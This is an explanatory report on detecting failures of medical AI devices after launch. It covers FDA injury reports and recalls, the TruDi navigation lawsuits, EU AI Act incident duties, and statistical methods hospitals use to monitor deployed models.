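Errors in surgical navigation are harder to investigate than a broken clamp, which an investigator can still examine months later, because the wrong image disappears from the screen when the operation ends. Suppose the screen shows an instrument several millimetres from an artery that it is actually touching, and the surgeon sees sudden bleeding. The hospital tells the maker that the navigation was inaccurate, and the maker asks for the system's logs. If nobody saved them, the maker can only report that it couldn't determine the cause, which might have been a software error, a sensor that slipped on the patient's head, or a mistake by staff in setting up the system.

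### TruDi before and after machine learning

TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, had sold TruDi for about three years when the company announced in 2021 that the software would use machine learning. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and has received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events since.

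According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Fluid from around the brain leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the injuries and either TruDi or its AI. It says the reports indicate only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. A report can't prove more than that, but most of the injury reports allege more, namely that the system gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments.

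But Acclarent had said that the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. A fault in that feature would be more likely to produce a bad route than a wrong instrument position. Adding the feature could have disrupted the rest of the software, but the published reports don't show whether it did.

### Why 100 reports are not a rate

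TruDi went from eight reports in about three years to at least 100 in about four, which is roughly nine times as many per year. The number of reports depends on three things:

$$\text{reports} = \text{operations} \times \text{share with a problem} \times \text{share of problems reported}$$

Only the middle term measures how safe the device is. The table uses invented numbers to show two very different histories that would both produce the published counts.

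| | Before machine learning | After, if use and reporting grew | After, if the device got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 6,000 | 40,000 | 8,000 |
| Operations with a problem | 100 (1 in 60) | 667 (1 in 60) | 1,250 (about 1 in 6) |
| Share of problems reported | 8% | 15% | 8% |
| Reports | 8 | 100 | 100 |

In the middle column, the device is as safe as before, but hospitals use it more and staff report a larger share of the problems. In the last column, use and reporting stay the same and problems become nine times as common.

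Use and reporting can grow for ordinary reasons. A new product usually sells slowly at first. Surgeons may be quicker to blame a device that has just had AI added, and a maker may first learn of an injury from a lawsuit. A new owner may sort complaints differently from the old one. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one incident, so 100 reports may describe fewer than 100 incidents.

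None of this clears TruDi. A ninefold rise is large enough to justify an investigation, and reporting could also have fallen short in the later period. The following data would go a long way towards an answer:

- The number of operations with each version of the software.
- Whether the machine-learning features were switched on in each operation.
- Logs of the positions the system displayed, with scans or video showing where the instruments really were.
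- Complications from every sinus operation at a group of hospitals, with and without TruDi, recorded in the same way before and after the update.

One hospital's records would not be enough to reveal a faulty update. Suppose one sinus operation in 2,000 causes a serious injury, and the update doubles that risk. A hospital that performs 500 of these operations a year would go from one injury every four years, on average, to one every two, and its surgeons would reasonably attribute the increase to chance.

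### The two lawsuits

Both stroke patients sued in Texas. Erin Ralph, who had her operation in June 2022, alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon. Donna Fernihough, who had hers in May 2023, alleges that Acclarent wanted AI in TruDi as a marketing tool and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed the system. Both cases were ongoing when Reuters published its investigation in February 2026.

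The same surgeon performed both operations, so the effect of the device can't be separated from that of anything else the two cases had in common. He had also been a paid consultant to Acclarent. The 80% figure, even if true, means little until somebody explains what the company was measuring. Labelling 80% of anatomical structures correctly is different from showing an instrument in the right place 80% of the time.

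A lawsuit can force a company to hand over test results and internal messages, which FDA reports seldom include. But a court order keeps some of the evidence in these cases secret, and Reuters could not check it. A settlement could end either case without a ruling on the software.

### Sixteen reports or one fault

Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about devices on the FDA's list of products that use AI. At least 115, or 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. That share is a poor estimate of how often the software was at fault, because a nurse may not know that software produced a wrong reading, or may blame the algorithm after misreading the display.

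According to at least 16 reports, Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal event. It attributed some of the others to problems with how data were displayed, and had told the FDA that "user confusion" caused some incidents. The company declined to explain each case fully. Outsiders can therefore count 16 failures or one, depending on how much they trust Medtronic's review. A display problem may be as serious for a patient as a missed detection if it hides the abnormal rhythm from her doctor.

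Another report, from June 2025, alleged that software called Sonio Detect mislabelled body parts in ultrasound images of fetuses. The report did not mention any harm to a patient, and the software's owner, Samsung Medison, says it does not indicate a safety issue.

Injury reports capture sudden, visible harm much better than missed diagnoses, which are one of the main risks of screening software. When the software misses a breast cancer, neither the woman nor her doctor is likely to connect the later diagnosis with a score they never saw, so they have little reason to complain.

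### Recalls in the first year

The maker of a recalled device may correct it where it is, for example with a software update, rather than have hospitals send it back. Recalls are firmer evidence of a fault than injury reports, because the maker or the FDA has decided that something needs correcting.

Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 FDA-authorised AI devices to 182 recalls, an average of three each. Reuters reports that 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. The 43% is a share of recalls, not of AI devices, most of which had no recall.

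Early recalls are consistent with companies selling AI devices before testing them enough, but also with the devices being new, since a new device can only have had early recalls. Suppose every device is recalled once, with equal probability at any time in its first four years. Eventually, 25% of recalls will be from the first year, but if researchers look when all the devices are two years old, half of the recalls they find will be. The FDA has authorised about half of its AI devices since 2022, so their age could explain part of the gap if the comparison group was older.

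A recall can also be a sign that a company is checking its product, since a company that never looks for faults will find few to correct. Some failures might never lead to a recall because the software is working as designed, for example when its threshold doesn't suit one hospital's X-ray machine.

### Three devices out of 1,357

Injury reports would be easier to interpret if trials had measured how patients fare with and without each device. Lunde (2026) searched a trial register and the medical literature for evidence on the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and 12 had posted results. Three had been tested on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or a return to hospital.

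A search like this can miss trials registered in another country or under a different product name. But even if it missed nine in ten, the true number would be about 30 devices, or 2%. Not every device needs such a trial. Showing that the image is accurate may be enough for software that sharpens a scan, but an alert meant to save lives needs evidence beyond accuracy, as the sepsis studies showed.

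The FDA doesn't require most AI devices to be tested on patients. A maker can instead show that its product is similar to one already on the market, even if the older product had no AI. Lunde argues that this route, weak financial incentives and the difficulty of running trials at several hospitals all discourage better studies. Other countries often rely on FDA clearance too, so a device with little evidence behind it can spread to places where nobody has tested it on local patients.

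The FDA has fewer specialists to examine AI devices. Current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one unit left in early 2025, through layoffs or by choice. Those who left had tried to break the models and checked whether performance got worse over time. Two former employees said the workload of some reviewers had nearly doubled. A government spokesperson said the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product and is still recruiting.

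### Registers that depend on the news

Many of the failures in this report involved no medical device. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, accepts submissions about any kind of AI harm, and its editors group reports of the same event into one entry. A monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to find and sort news articles about AI incidents. Both rely largely on press reports.

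An AI-written note that omits a patient's allergy probably won't get into an incident register, because no newspaper will hear of it, while a false headline about a famous defendant easily will. The registers help researchers find the original reports, but because they contain only mistakes that someone noticed, they can't show whether failures are becoming more common.

Hospitals gained a new reporting channel in August 2026, when the patient safety organisation ECRI opened its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, 2026). This could fill a gap, because vendors usually sell AI scribes as administrative software, not medical devices, so the FDA's rules generally don't require anyone to report a mistake in a note. But ECRI's network still depends on staff noticing an error and finding time to describe it, so its totals won't show how often errors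 occur either.

### The European duty to report

The European Union's AI Act will require companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An organisation that uses the system must tell the provider about any serious incident it identifies.

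This duty applies only to high-risk systems, and in 2026 the EU postponed the rules for those systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who is entitled to welfare. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including many medical devices. In practice, the reporting duty should begin on the same dates. The Act generally exempts systems already on the market by then, unless their design changes significantly.

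The AI Act's new reporting duty will add less for medical devices than it seems to, because European device law already requires makers to report deaths and serious injuries. Under the Act, they must file a further report only if an incident breaches fundamental rights. The duty matters more for public services. A fraud model like the Dutch tax authority's would probably count as high-risk, and discrimination by it could be a reportable incident. Robodebt probably wouldn't have been covered, because the Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

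Since August 2025, four months after the GPT-4o failure, companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Neither duty requires the authorities to publish the reports, so a regulator could learn of a European incident without the public finding out.

### Who should watch generative devices?

The FDA published a discussion paper in August 2026 on medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains why these devices are hard to monitor. The same device can give different answers to similar questions, and its behaviour can change when someone updates the model or its instructions. Many are also built on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company developed and may reveal little about.

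Suppose a firm sells a symptom checker built on another company's foundation model. The model's developer updates it, and the checker begins telling some patients with chest pain to wait until morning. A hospital that notices will report the checker, although the firm that sells it changed nothing and may not know about the update. Katten, a law firm, points out that monitoring may therefore need to cover the foundation model as well as the product. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the FDA has suggested that model developers could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about their models, but device companies would still have to prove their own products are safe.

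MedTech Dive reports that the agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a generative AI device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. The results of that change would depend heavily on who does the monitoring.

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that more than 500 comments had come in. Groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because they consider the companies best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, 2026). NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that in November the American Medical Association adopted a policy that the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable when a defective AI product harms a patient.

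Business groups are more worried about the burden of new rules. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce accepts that monitoring should reflect a device's risk, but asks the FDA to avoid sharp categories in which a small difference in description brings much heavier duties. It also asks the agency to consider whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it. That is reasonable in principle, though automation bias weakens such a review.

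When the FDA asked in 2025 how to monitor AI devices in general, patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring, and device companies wanted the FDA to use its existing rules, according to Healthcare Dive. CTA, a technology trade association, acknowledged in a letter to the agency that few established protocols existed for who should monitor generative tools and how, but it also opposed burdensome mandates.

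The doctors and hospitals have the better argument about the software itself. A maker can find out when it changed its product and can compare results from hundreds of hospitals, whereas a small hospital may have neither the data nor the staff. But hospitals hold the records of what happens to patients, and without them a maker can't tell whether its device's advice was right. A duty on makers would work only if hospitals also had to measure how the device performs on their own patients and supply the outcomes.

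The FDA has not chosen between these positions. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that it is not even draft guidance and proposes no change in policy. For now, a hospital whose symptom checker seriously injures a patient must tell the maker within ten working days, just as it would if a broken surgical clamp had caused the injury.

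## Checking a system while it runs

Injury reports reach an operator only after someone notices that something has gone wrong. To find a failure earlier, the operator has to look for it, but there is little published evidence on how well this works. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases for studies of clinical AI after its development and found only 18 that qualified. Few of these followed a system in live use. The review left out vendors' documents and hospitals' internal reports, so operators may do more checking than they publish.

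### Silent running before launch

In silent running, a system scores live cases, but the people who make decisions don't see its output. The system has to work with whatever the hospital's computers send it, including late results and unfamiliar image formats, whereas developers' test files usually contain records that someone has selected and cleaned.

*The silent trial* (2022) describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. Its AUROC was 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than guessing, when it ran silently, without affecting any infant's care. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the format of the images all differed from the development data. After they corrected for these differences, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent cases.

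Silent running also shows how common the outcome is among live cases. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* reports on 375 chest X-rays that a hospital's system scored silently in May and June 2020. Patients got worse within four days in 10.1% of these cases, compared with 20.3% in the test data. If a model had 80% sensitivity and specificity in both settings, about half of its flags would be correct on the test data, but only 31% would be correct in the hospital.

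Hospitals can often approve silent running quickly because it carries little risk. In an NHS project described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, local managers could treat the silent run as a service evaluation because nobody's care changed. But collecting enough cases takes time. A children's hospital needed six months to gather 1,052 admissions for *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*. Of the 375 COVID-19 cases above, only 38 ended in deterioration.

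Silent running can't show what people will do with the output, such as whether nurses will ignore the alerts or a radiologist will accept a wrong suggestion. It also can't reveal a fault that begins after launch, like the jump in flags that followed the X-ray software upgrades in Aberdeen.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

The most direct way to check a running system is to compare its predictions with what happened to each person. This shows whether sensitivity or calibration has changed, but only once the outcomes are known. By then, staff may have changed those outcomes by acting on the predictions.

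In a hypothetical ward of 1,000 patients, a model flags 100 as likely to become seriously ill. Without treatment, 40 of them would. Staff treat the flagged patients early and prevent 30 of the 40 cases.

| | If nobody had acted | After early treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who became seriously ill | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Other patients who became seriously ill | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
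| Share of flags that look right | 40% | 10% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 67% | 33% |

Each of the 30 patients whom staff treated in time now looks like a false alarm. The model appears worse as staff respond better, so a manager who sees only the last column might switch off alerts that are preventing serious illness. Alerts can also make a model look better than it is, as when a sepsis alert prompts the tests that researchers use to identify sepsis.

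A hospital could hide the flags for a random group of patients and judge the model on that group alone. Doctors' responses to the flags would then not affect the result, but doctors who believe the flags help will find it hard to justify withholding them. The hospital could also compare the model's current results with those from silent running, when nobody could act on the predictions. That comparison becomes less reliable as the patients and treatments change.

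Kopanitsa suggests relying more on signals that appear before staff have had time to respond, such as missing data. These can warn of a problem early, but they don't measure whether the model's predictions are right.

### Re-reading cases that the system cleared

Operators usually check the cases their system flags, because somebody has to look at those anyway. As with fraud investigations, this reveals false alarms but not misses. Suppose software flags 100 of 1,000 scans, and doctors confirm disease in 60 of them. The software's sensitivity is 100% if none of the other 900 patients has the disease, but only 50% if 60 of them do. Checking the 100 flagged scans can't show which is true.

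The problem is most serious where software clears cases with no human reader. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) examines whether British hospitals could let AI report normal chest X-rays by itself. Britain has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. At present, hospitals can find mistakes through discrepancy audits, which look for disagreements between reports. If no radiologist reports the normal X-rays, hospitals will have nothing to compare the AI's reports with.

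Nash and colleagues therefore suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays the AI has called normal. They think reports of harm can't replace these checks, because people report so few of the problems they have with medical devices.

How many X-rays should the radiologists re-read? If a share *p* of the cleared scans hide a missed finding, and a radiologist re-reads *n* of them at random, then

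$$\text{chance of finding no misses} = (1 - p)^n$$

If the system missed something in 0.5% of scans, a radiologist who re-reads 200 of them has a 37% chance of finding no misses. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the radiologist has to re-read 598.

| Cleared scans with a missed finding | Chance that 200 re-reads find none | Re-reads for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 149 |
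| 0.5% | 37% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 82% | 2,995 |

This assumes that the second reader notices every missed finding. If she notices only 80% of them, she needs 748 scans instead of 598.

Finding one miss is also easier than finding out whether misses have become more common. At a rate of 0.5%, a sample of 598 contains three misses on average. If the rate doubles, the average rises to six, but about 8% of samples would contain six or more even at the original rate. An operator who wants to notice a doubling quickly needs a much larger sample.

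A random sample can also miss a fault that affects only a few patients. If a new X-ray machine takes 5% of the pictures, only about 30 of the 598 will come from it. The hospital can solve this by re-reading more pictures from the new machine for the first few months.

Re-reading also gives radiologists and trainees normal X-rays to look at. Radiologists who see only difficult cases may lose their sense of what a normal X-ray looks like, and trainees need normal cases to learn from. They would still see some without re-reading, though. In studies that set the threshold to catch more than 99% of abnormal X-rays, specificity was only 28% to 67%, so the software would have left at least a third of the normal ones for a person to read.

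British law doesn't yet allow this kind of reporting, because a human operator must sign off every report. One company, Oxipit, already has a European safety certificate (a CE mark) for software that reports normal chest X-rays on its own.

### Testing for changed inputs

An operator can also compare incoming data with the data from the original tests, which doesn't require outcomes or a second reader. For a single measurement such as age, one standard method is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of patients below each age in the two sets of data and finds the largest gap. If 30% of the test patients were under 50 but only 18% of this month's are, the gap at that age is 12 percentage points. The test then calculates how often chance alone would produce a largest gap at least as big as the one observed.

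Dolin and colleagues argue that operators should check separately whether the data have changed and whether the model has got worse. With a million records in each set, a difference of two months in average age would be too large to be due to chance but would hardly affect most models. They therefore propose a second test, which raises an alarm only if performance has fallen by more than a margin the operator chose in advance. That test needs outcome labels, and they describe the scarcity of these labels as an unsolved problem.

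Tests of the inputs can also miss concept drift, because the link between inputs and outcomes can change while the inputs look the same.

Images are harder to compare than ages. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) used a separate AI model to turn each chest X-ray into a list of numbers, and software picked out X-rays whose numbers were far from the usual pattern. These were a small proportion of the X-rays, and most had quality problems that staff could correct.

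The researchers tested the service on past X-rays at two NHS trusts, using two commercial AI products. They also tracked how often each product reported a given finding, adjusting for patients' age and sex. They used a CUSUM chart, which adds up small evidence of change from one case to the next. Random ups and downs largely cancel out, while a lasting shift builds up until it crosses a limit. The rates of most findings remained stable.

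Finally, Luis and colleagues tracked how often four readers at each trust accepted or rejected the AI's results, on ten occasions over three months. Agreement stayed level at one trust but rose at the other, which they interpret as a possible sign of growing automation bias. The readers may instead have learned when the AI was right, and agreement rates alone don't show which happened. Including some results known to be wrong would help, because a reader who has become too trusting will accept more of them.

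The test was a simulation, and some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company behind the service. Nobody extracted the second trust's data on inputs and AI results before the 30-day deletion limit, so those parts of the study cover only one trust. A real operator could lose evidence of a failure in the same way.

### Why frequent checks raise false alarms

Statistical tests often use a 5% limit, which means that if nothing has changed, there is a 5% chance of a false alarm. A hospital that runs such a test every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the weeks are independent:

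$$1 - 0.95^{52} \approx 93\%$$

An organization that tests 20 measurements a week, each with a 5% false alarm rate, should expect about 52 false alarms a year. The staff who investigate them may develop the same alert fatigue as nurses who see too many sepsis alerts.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 52 tests, each would raise an alarm only if the probability of getting its result by chance was below about 0.1%. This keeps the yearly risk of a false alarm below 5%, but makes real changes harder to detect.

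In a newer approach, the operator bets imaginary money that something has changed. The operator starts with one dollar and stakes part of the balance before each new batch of data, at odds that would be fair if nothing had changed. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning one dollar into 20 is at most one in 20. An operator who raises an alarm only on reaching 20 dollars can therefore check the data every day and still have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

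An operator who tracks many measurements may prefer to limit the share of alarms that are false instead of trying to avoid every false alarm. Dolin and colleagues recommend both kinds of method, and call monitoring "statistically valid" only if it gives explicit guarantees about error rates.

Luis and colleagues simulated 5,000 runs in which nothing changed and set each chart's limit so that about 5% of those runs gave a false alarm. That is sound for a single chart, but a product that reports ten findings needs 20 charts, one for a rise and one for a fall in each finding. If the charts were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among them would be 64%.

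### Missing data, late data and software that stops

Some of the most useful signals need very little statistics. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, monitors 17 imaging algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. A weekly email lists how many times each one ran, and for two of them that number dropped to zero.

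One of these algorithms maps nerve fibres in the brain. Staff at the scanner had renamed a series of images, so the image-sorting software no longer recognised it. The other algorithm, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, had stopped getting images after a change in the computer system. The clinic repaired the connection to the first algorithm and retired the second because a similar model was already in use.

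A count shows only that software has stopped or is running unusually often. To find wrong output, Cook and colleagues depend on people who review the results and report errors.

Missing and late data can be a sign of problems while a system is still producing scores. Kopanitsa's study, published in July 2026, examined whether this held for four systems, which predicted deterioration on hospital wards (A), sepsis (B), diagnoses in specialist clinics (C) and bad outcomes after a scan (D). Each made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. For each month after launch, Kopanitsa compared the predictions' accuracy with the share of inputs missing and how long data took to arrive.

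Calibration slope is one measure of calibration. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.71 and no other error, patients with a predicted risk of 80% would have an actual risk of about 73%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% would have an actual risk of about 17%.

| System | AUROC: before launch, first six months, later | Calibration slope: before launch, first six months, later |
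|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In systems A and B, the slope fell clearly in the first six months, while the change in AUROC was small enough to be due to chance. Kopanitsa goes too far in presenting this as a pattern across the systems, because system D's AUROC had already dropped by 0.03 in the same period, and the fall in its slope could have been due to chance.

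The slope was lower in months when more data were missing. On a standardised scale, the association was −0.42 in system A and −0.38 in system B, compared with −0.05 and −0.04 for changes in patient demographics. The association with late data was similar but weaker, and in system C it could have been due to chance. The missing items were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes.

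Missing data rose before calibration worsened or at the same time. Even when both happen together, missing data can serve as an early warning, because a hospital can count missing inputs immediately but has to wait for outcomes before it can calculate calibration. Neither signal would have helped in Aberdeen, where the images arrived complete and on time but looked different.

All four systems belonged to one healthcare organisation, and the study doesn't name them, so outsiders can't check the results against other hospitals that use the same products. Kopanitsa's combined analysis of these observational data allowed for a general trend over time, but another change in the same months could have affected both the missing data and the calibration. The study also excluded systems that the organisation had retrained or adjusted, so it may overstate how common decline is at hospitals that maintain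 their models.

### Grading generated text

Operators of a generative system usually grade a sample of its answers, because there is no single outcome to compare each answer with. The sample has to be large to catch a rare error, as with re-reading X-rays.

A second language model can grade far more answers than people can, but it makes mistakes of its own. Suppose 200 of 10,000 answers are wrong, and the grader catches 90% of the wrong answers but also rejects 5% of the good ones. It rejects 180 wrong answers and 490 good ones, so the error rate appears to be 6.7% when it is really 2%. The operator can correct for this:

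$$\text{true error rate} = \frac{\text{share rejected} - \text{share of good answers rejected}}{\text{share of wrong answers rejected} - \text{share of good answers rejected}} = \frac{0.067 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 2\%$$

To use the formula, people need to know the grader's two rates, which they can only find by grading some of the same answers themselves. They have to repeat this whenever the grading model changes. If an update makes the grader stricter, the system will seem to have got worse even though its answers are the same.

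Some losses of quality don't affect the usual measures. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a study by Pandey of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. In one case, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of testing while the variety of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. No standard measure detected more than two of seven kinds of failure.

If 87% of patients have a normal examination, an AI scribe that started writing "normal" for everyone would still be right 87% of the time. An operator who tracked only average accuracy might not notice that its notes were wrong for the other 13%. Counting how many notes contain the same sentences would reveal the change.

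Bajaj distinguishes failures that no available signal could reveal from those that a known check would have caught if it had been installed. In Bajaj's collection, such a check would have caught most of the failures that involved faulty monitoring, changes in a model or poor connections to other software. Of 36 real incidents with public records, 53% had raised no alarm, though the collection, like any incident register, leaves out failures that nobody discovered. Pandey helped label Bajaj's incidents, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

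### How many hospitals monitor their systems?

In 2024, 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI connected to their patient records, according to ASTP, the federal office for health information technology. Of these hospitals, 79% said they evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after launch, including 58% that did so for most or all of them. Another 18% didn't know whether their models were evaluated or monitored.

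These figures probably overstate how much useful checking hospitals do. About half the hospitals responded, and they reported on themselves. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that the survey asked what proportion of models a hospital had checked with its own data. A hospital that looks at one chart a year could give the same answer as one that re-reads cases every week.

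The question was also limited to predictive AI. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that the share of hospitals using generative AI rose from 32% in 2024 to 77% in 2025, mostly because of AI scribes. The 79% therefore doesn't measure whether anyone checks the notes those scribes write.

Makers often have no monitoring plan either. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had one.

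### Cost and staff

Hospitals' main objection is that monitoring takes money and people they don't have. Healthcare Dive lists the labour of managing AI tools among the reasons adoption is difficult. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) counts unequal capacity to oversee AI among four critical gaps in American regulation. Large hospitals and those in a group are more likely than small or independent ones to test models for accuracy and bias on their own patients.

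The time that checking takes depends heavily on the method. Re-reading 598 X-rays at two minutes each takes about 20 hours. If the AI clears 20,000 X-rays a year, that is about 3% of the reading time it saves. At a small hospital where it clears 2,000 a year, re-reading the same number takes about 30% of the time saved, which removes much of the reason for buying the software.

Small hospitals could share the work. The American College of Radiology runs a monitoring service called Assess-AI, which *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends alongside tests at each hospital. In the service that Luis and colleagues tested, each hospital processes its own images and shares only totals, which protects patients' privacy. But a pooled average can hide a fault at one hospital, so each hospital still needs some figures of its own.

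Counting runs and missing inputs takes much less work, because computers already record most of the data. The Mayo Clinic's weekly email takes no radiologist's time until a number looks wrong. Someone with the authority to act then has to find out why. Kopanitsa recommends that hospitals decide before launch which signals should lead to an investigation, a new threshold or a temporary shutdown.
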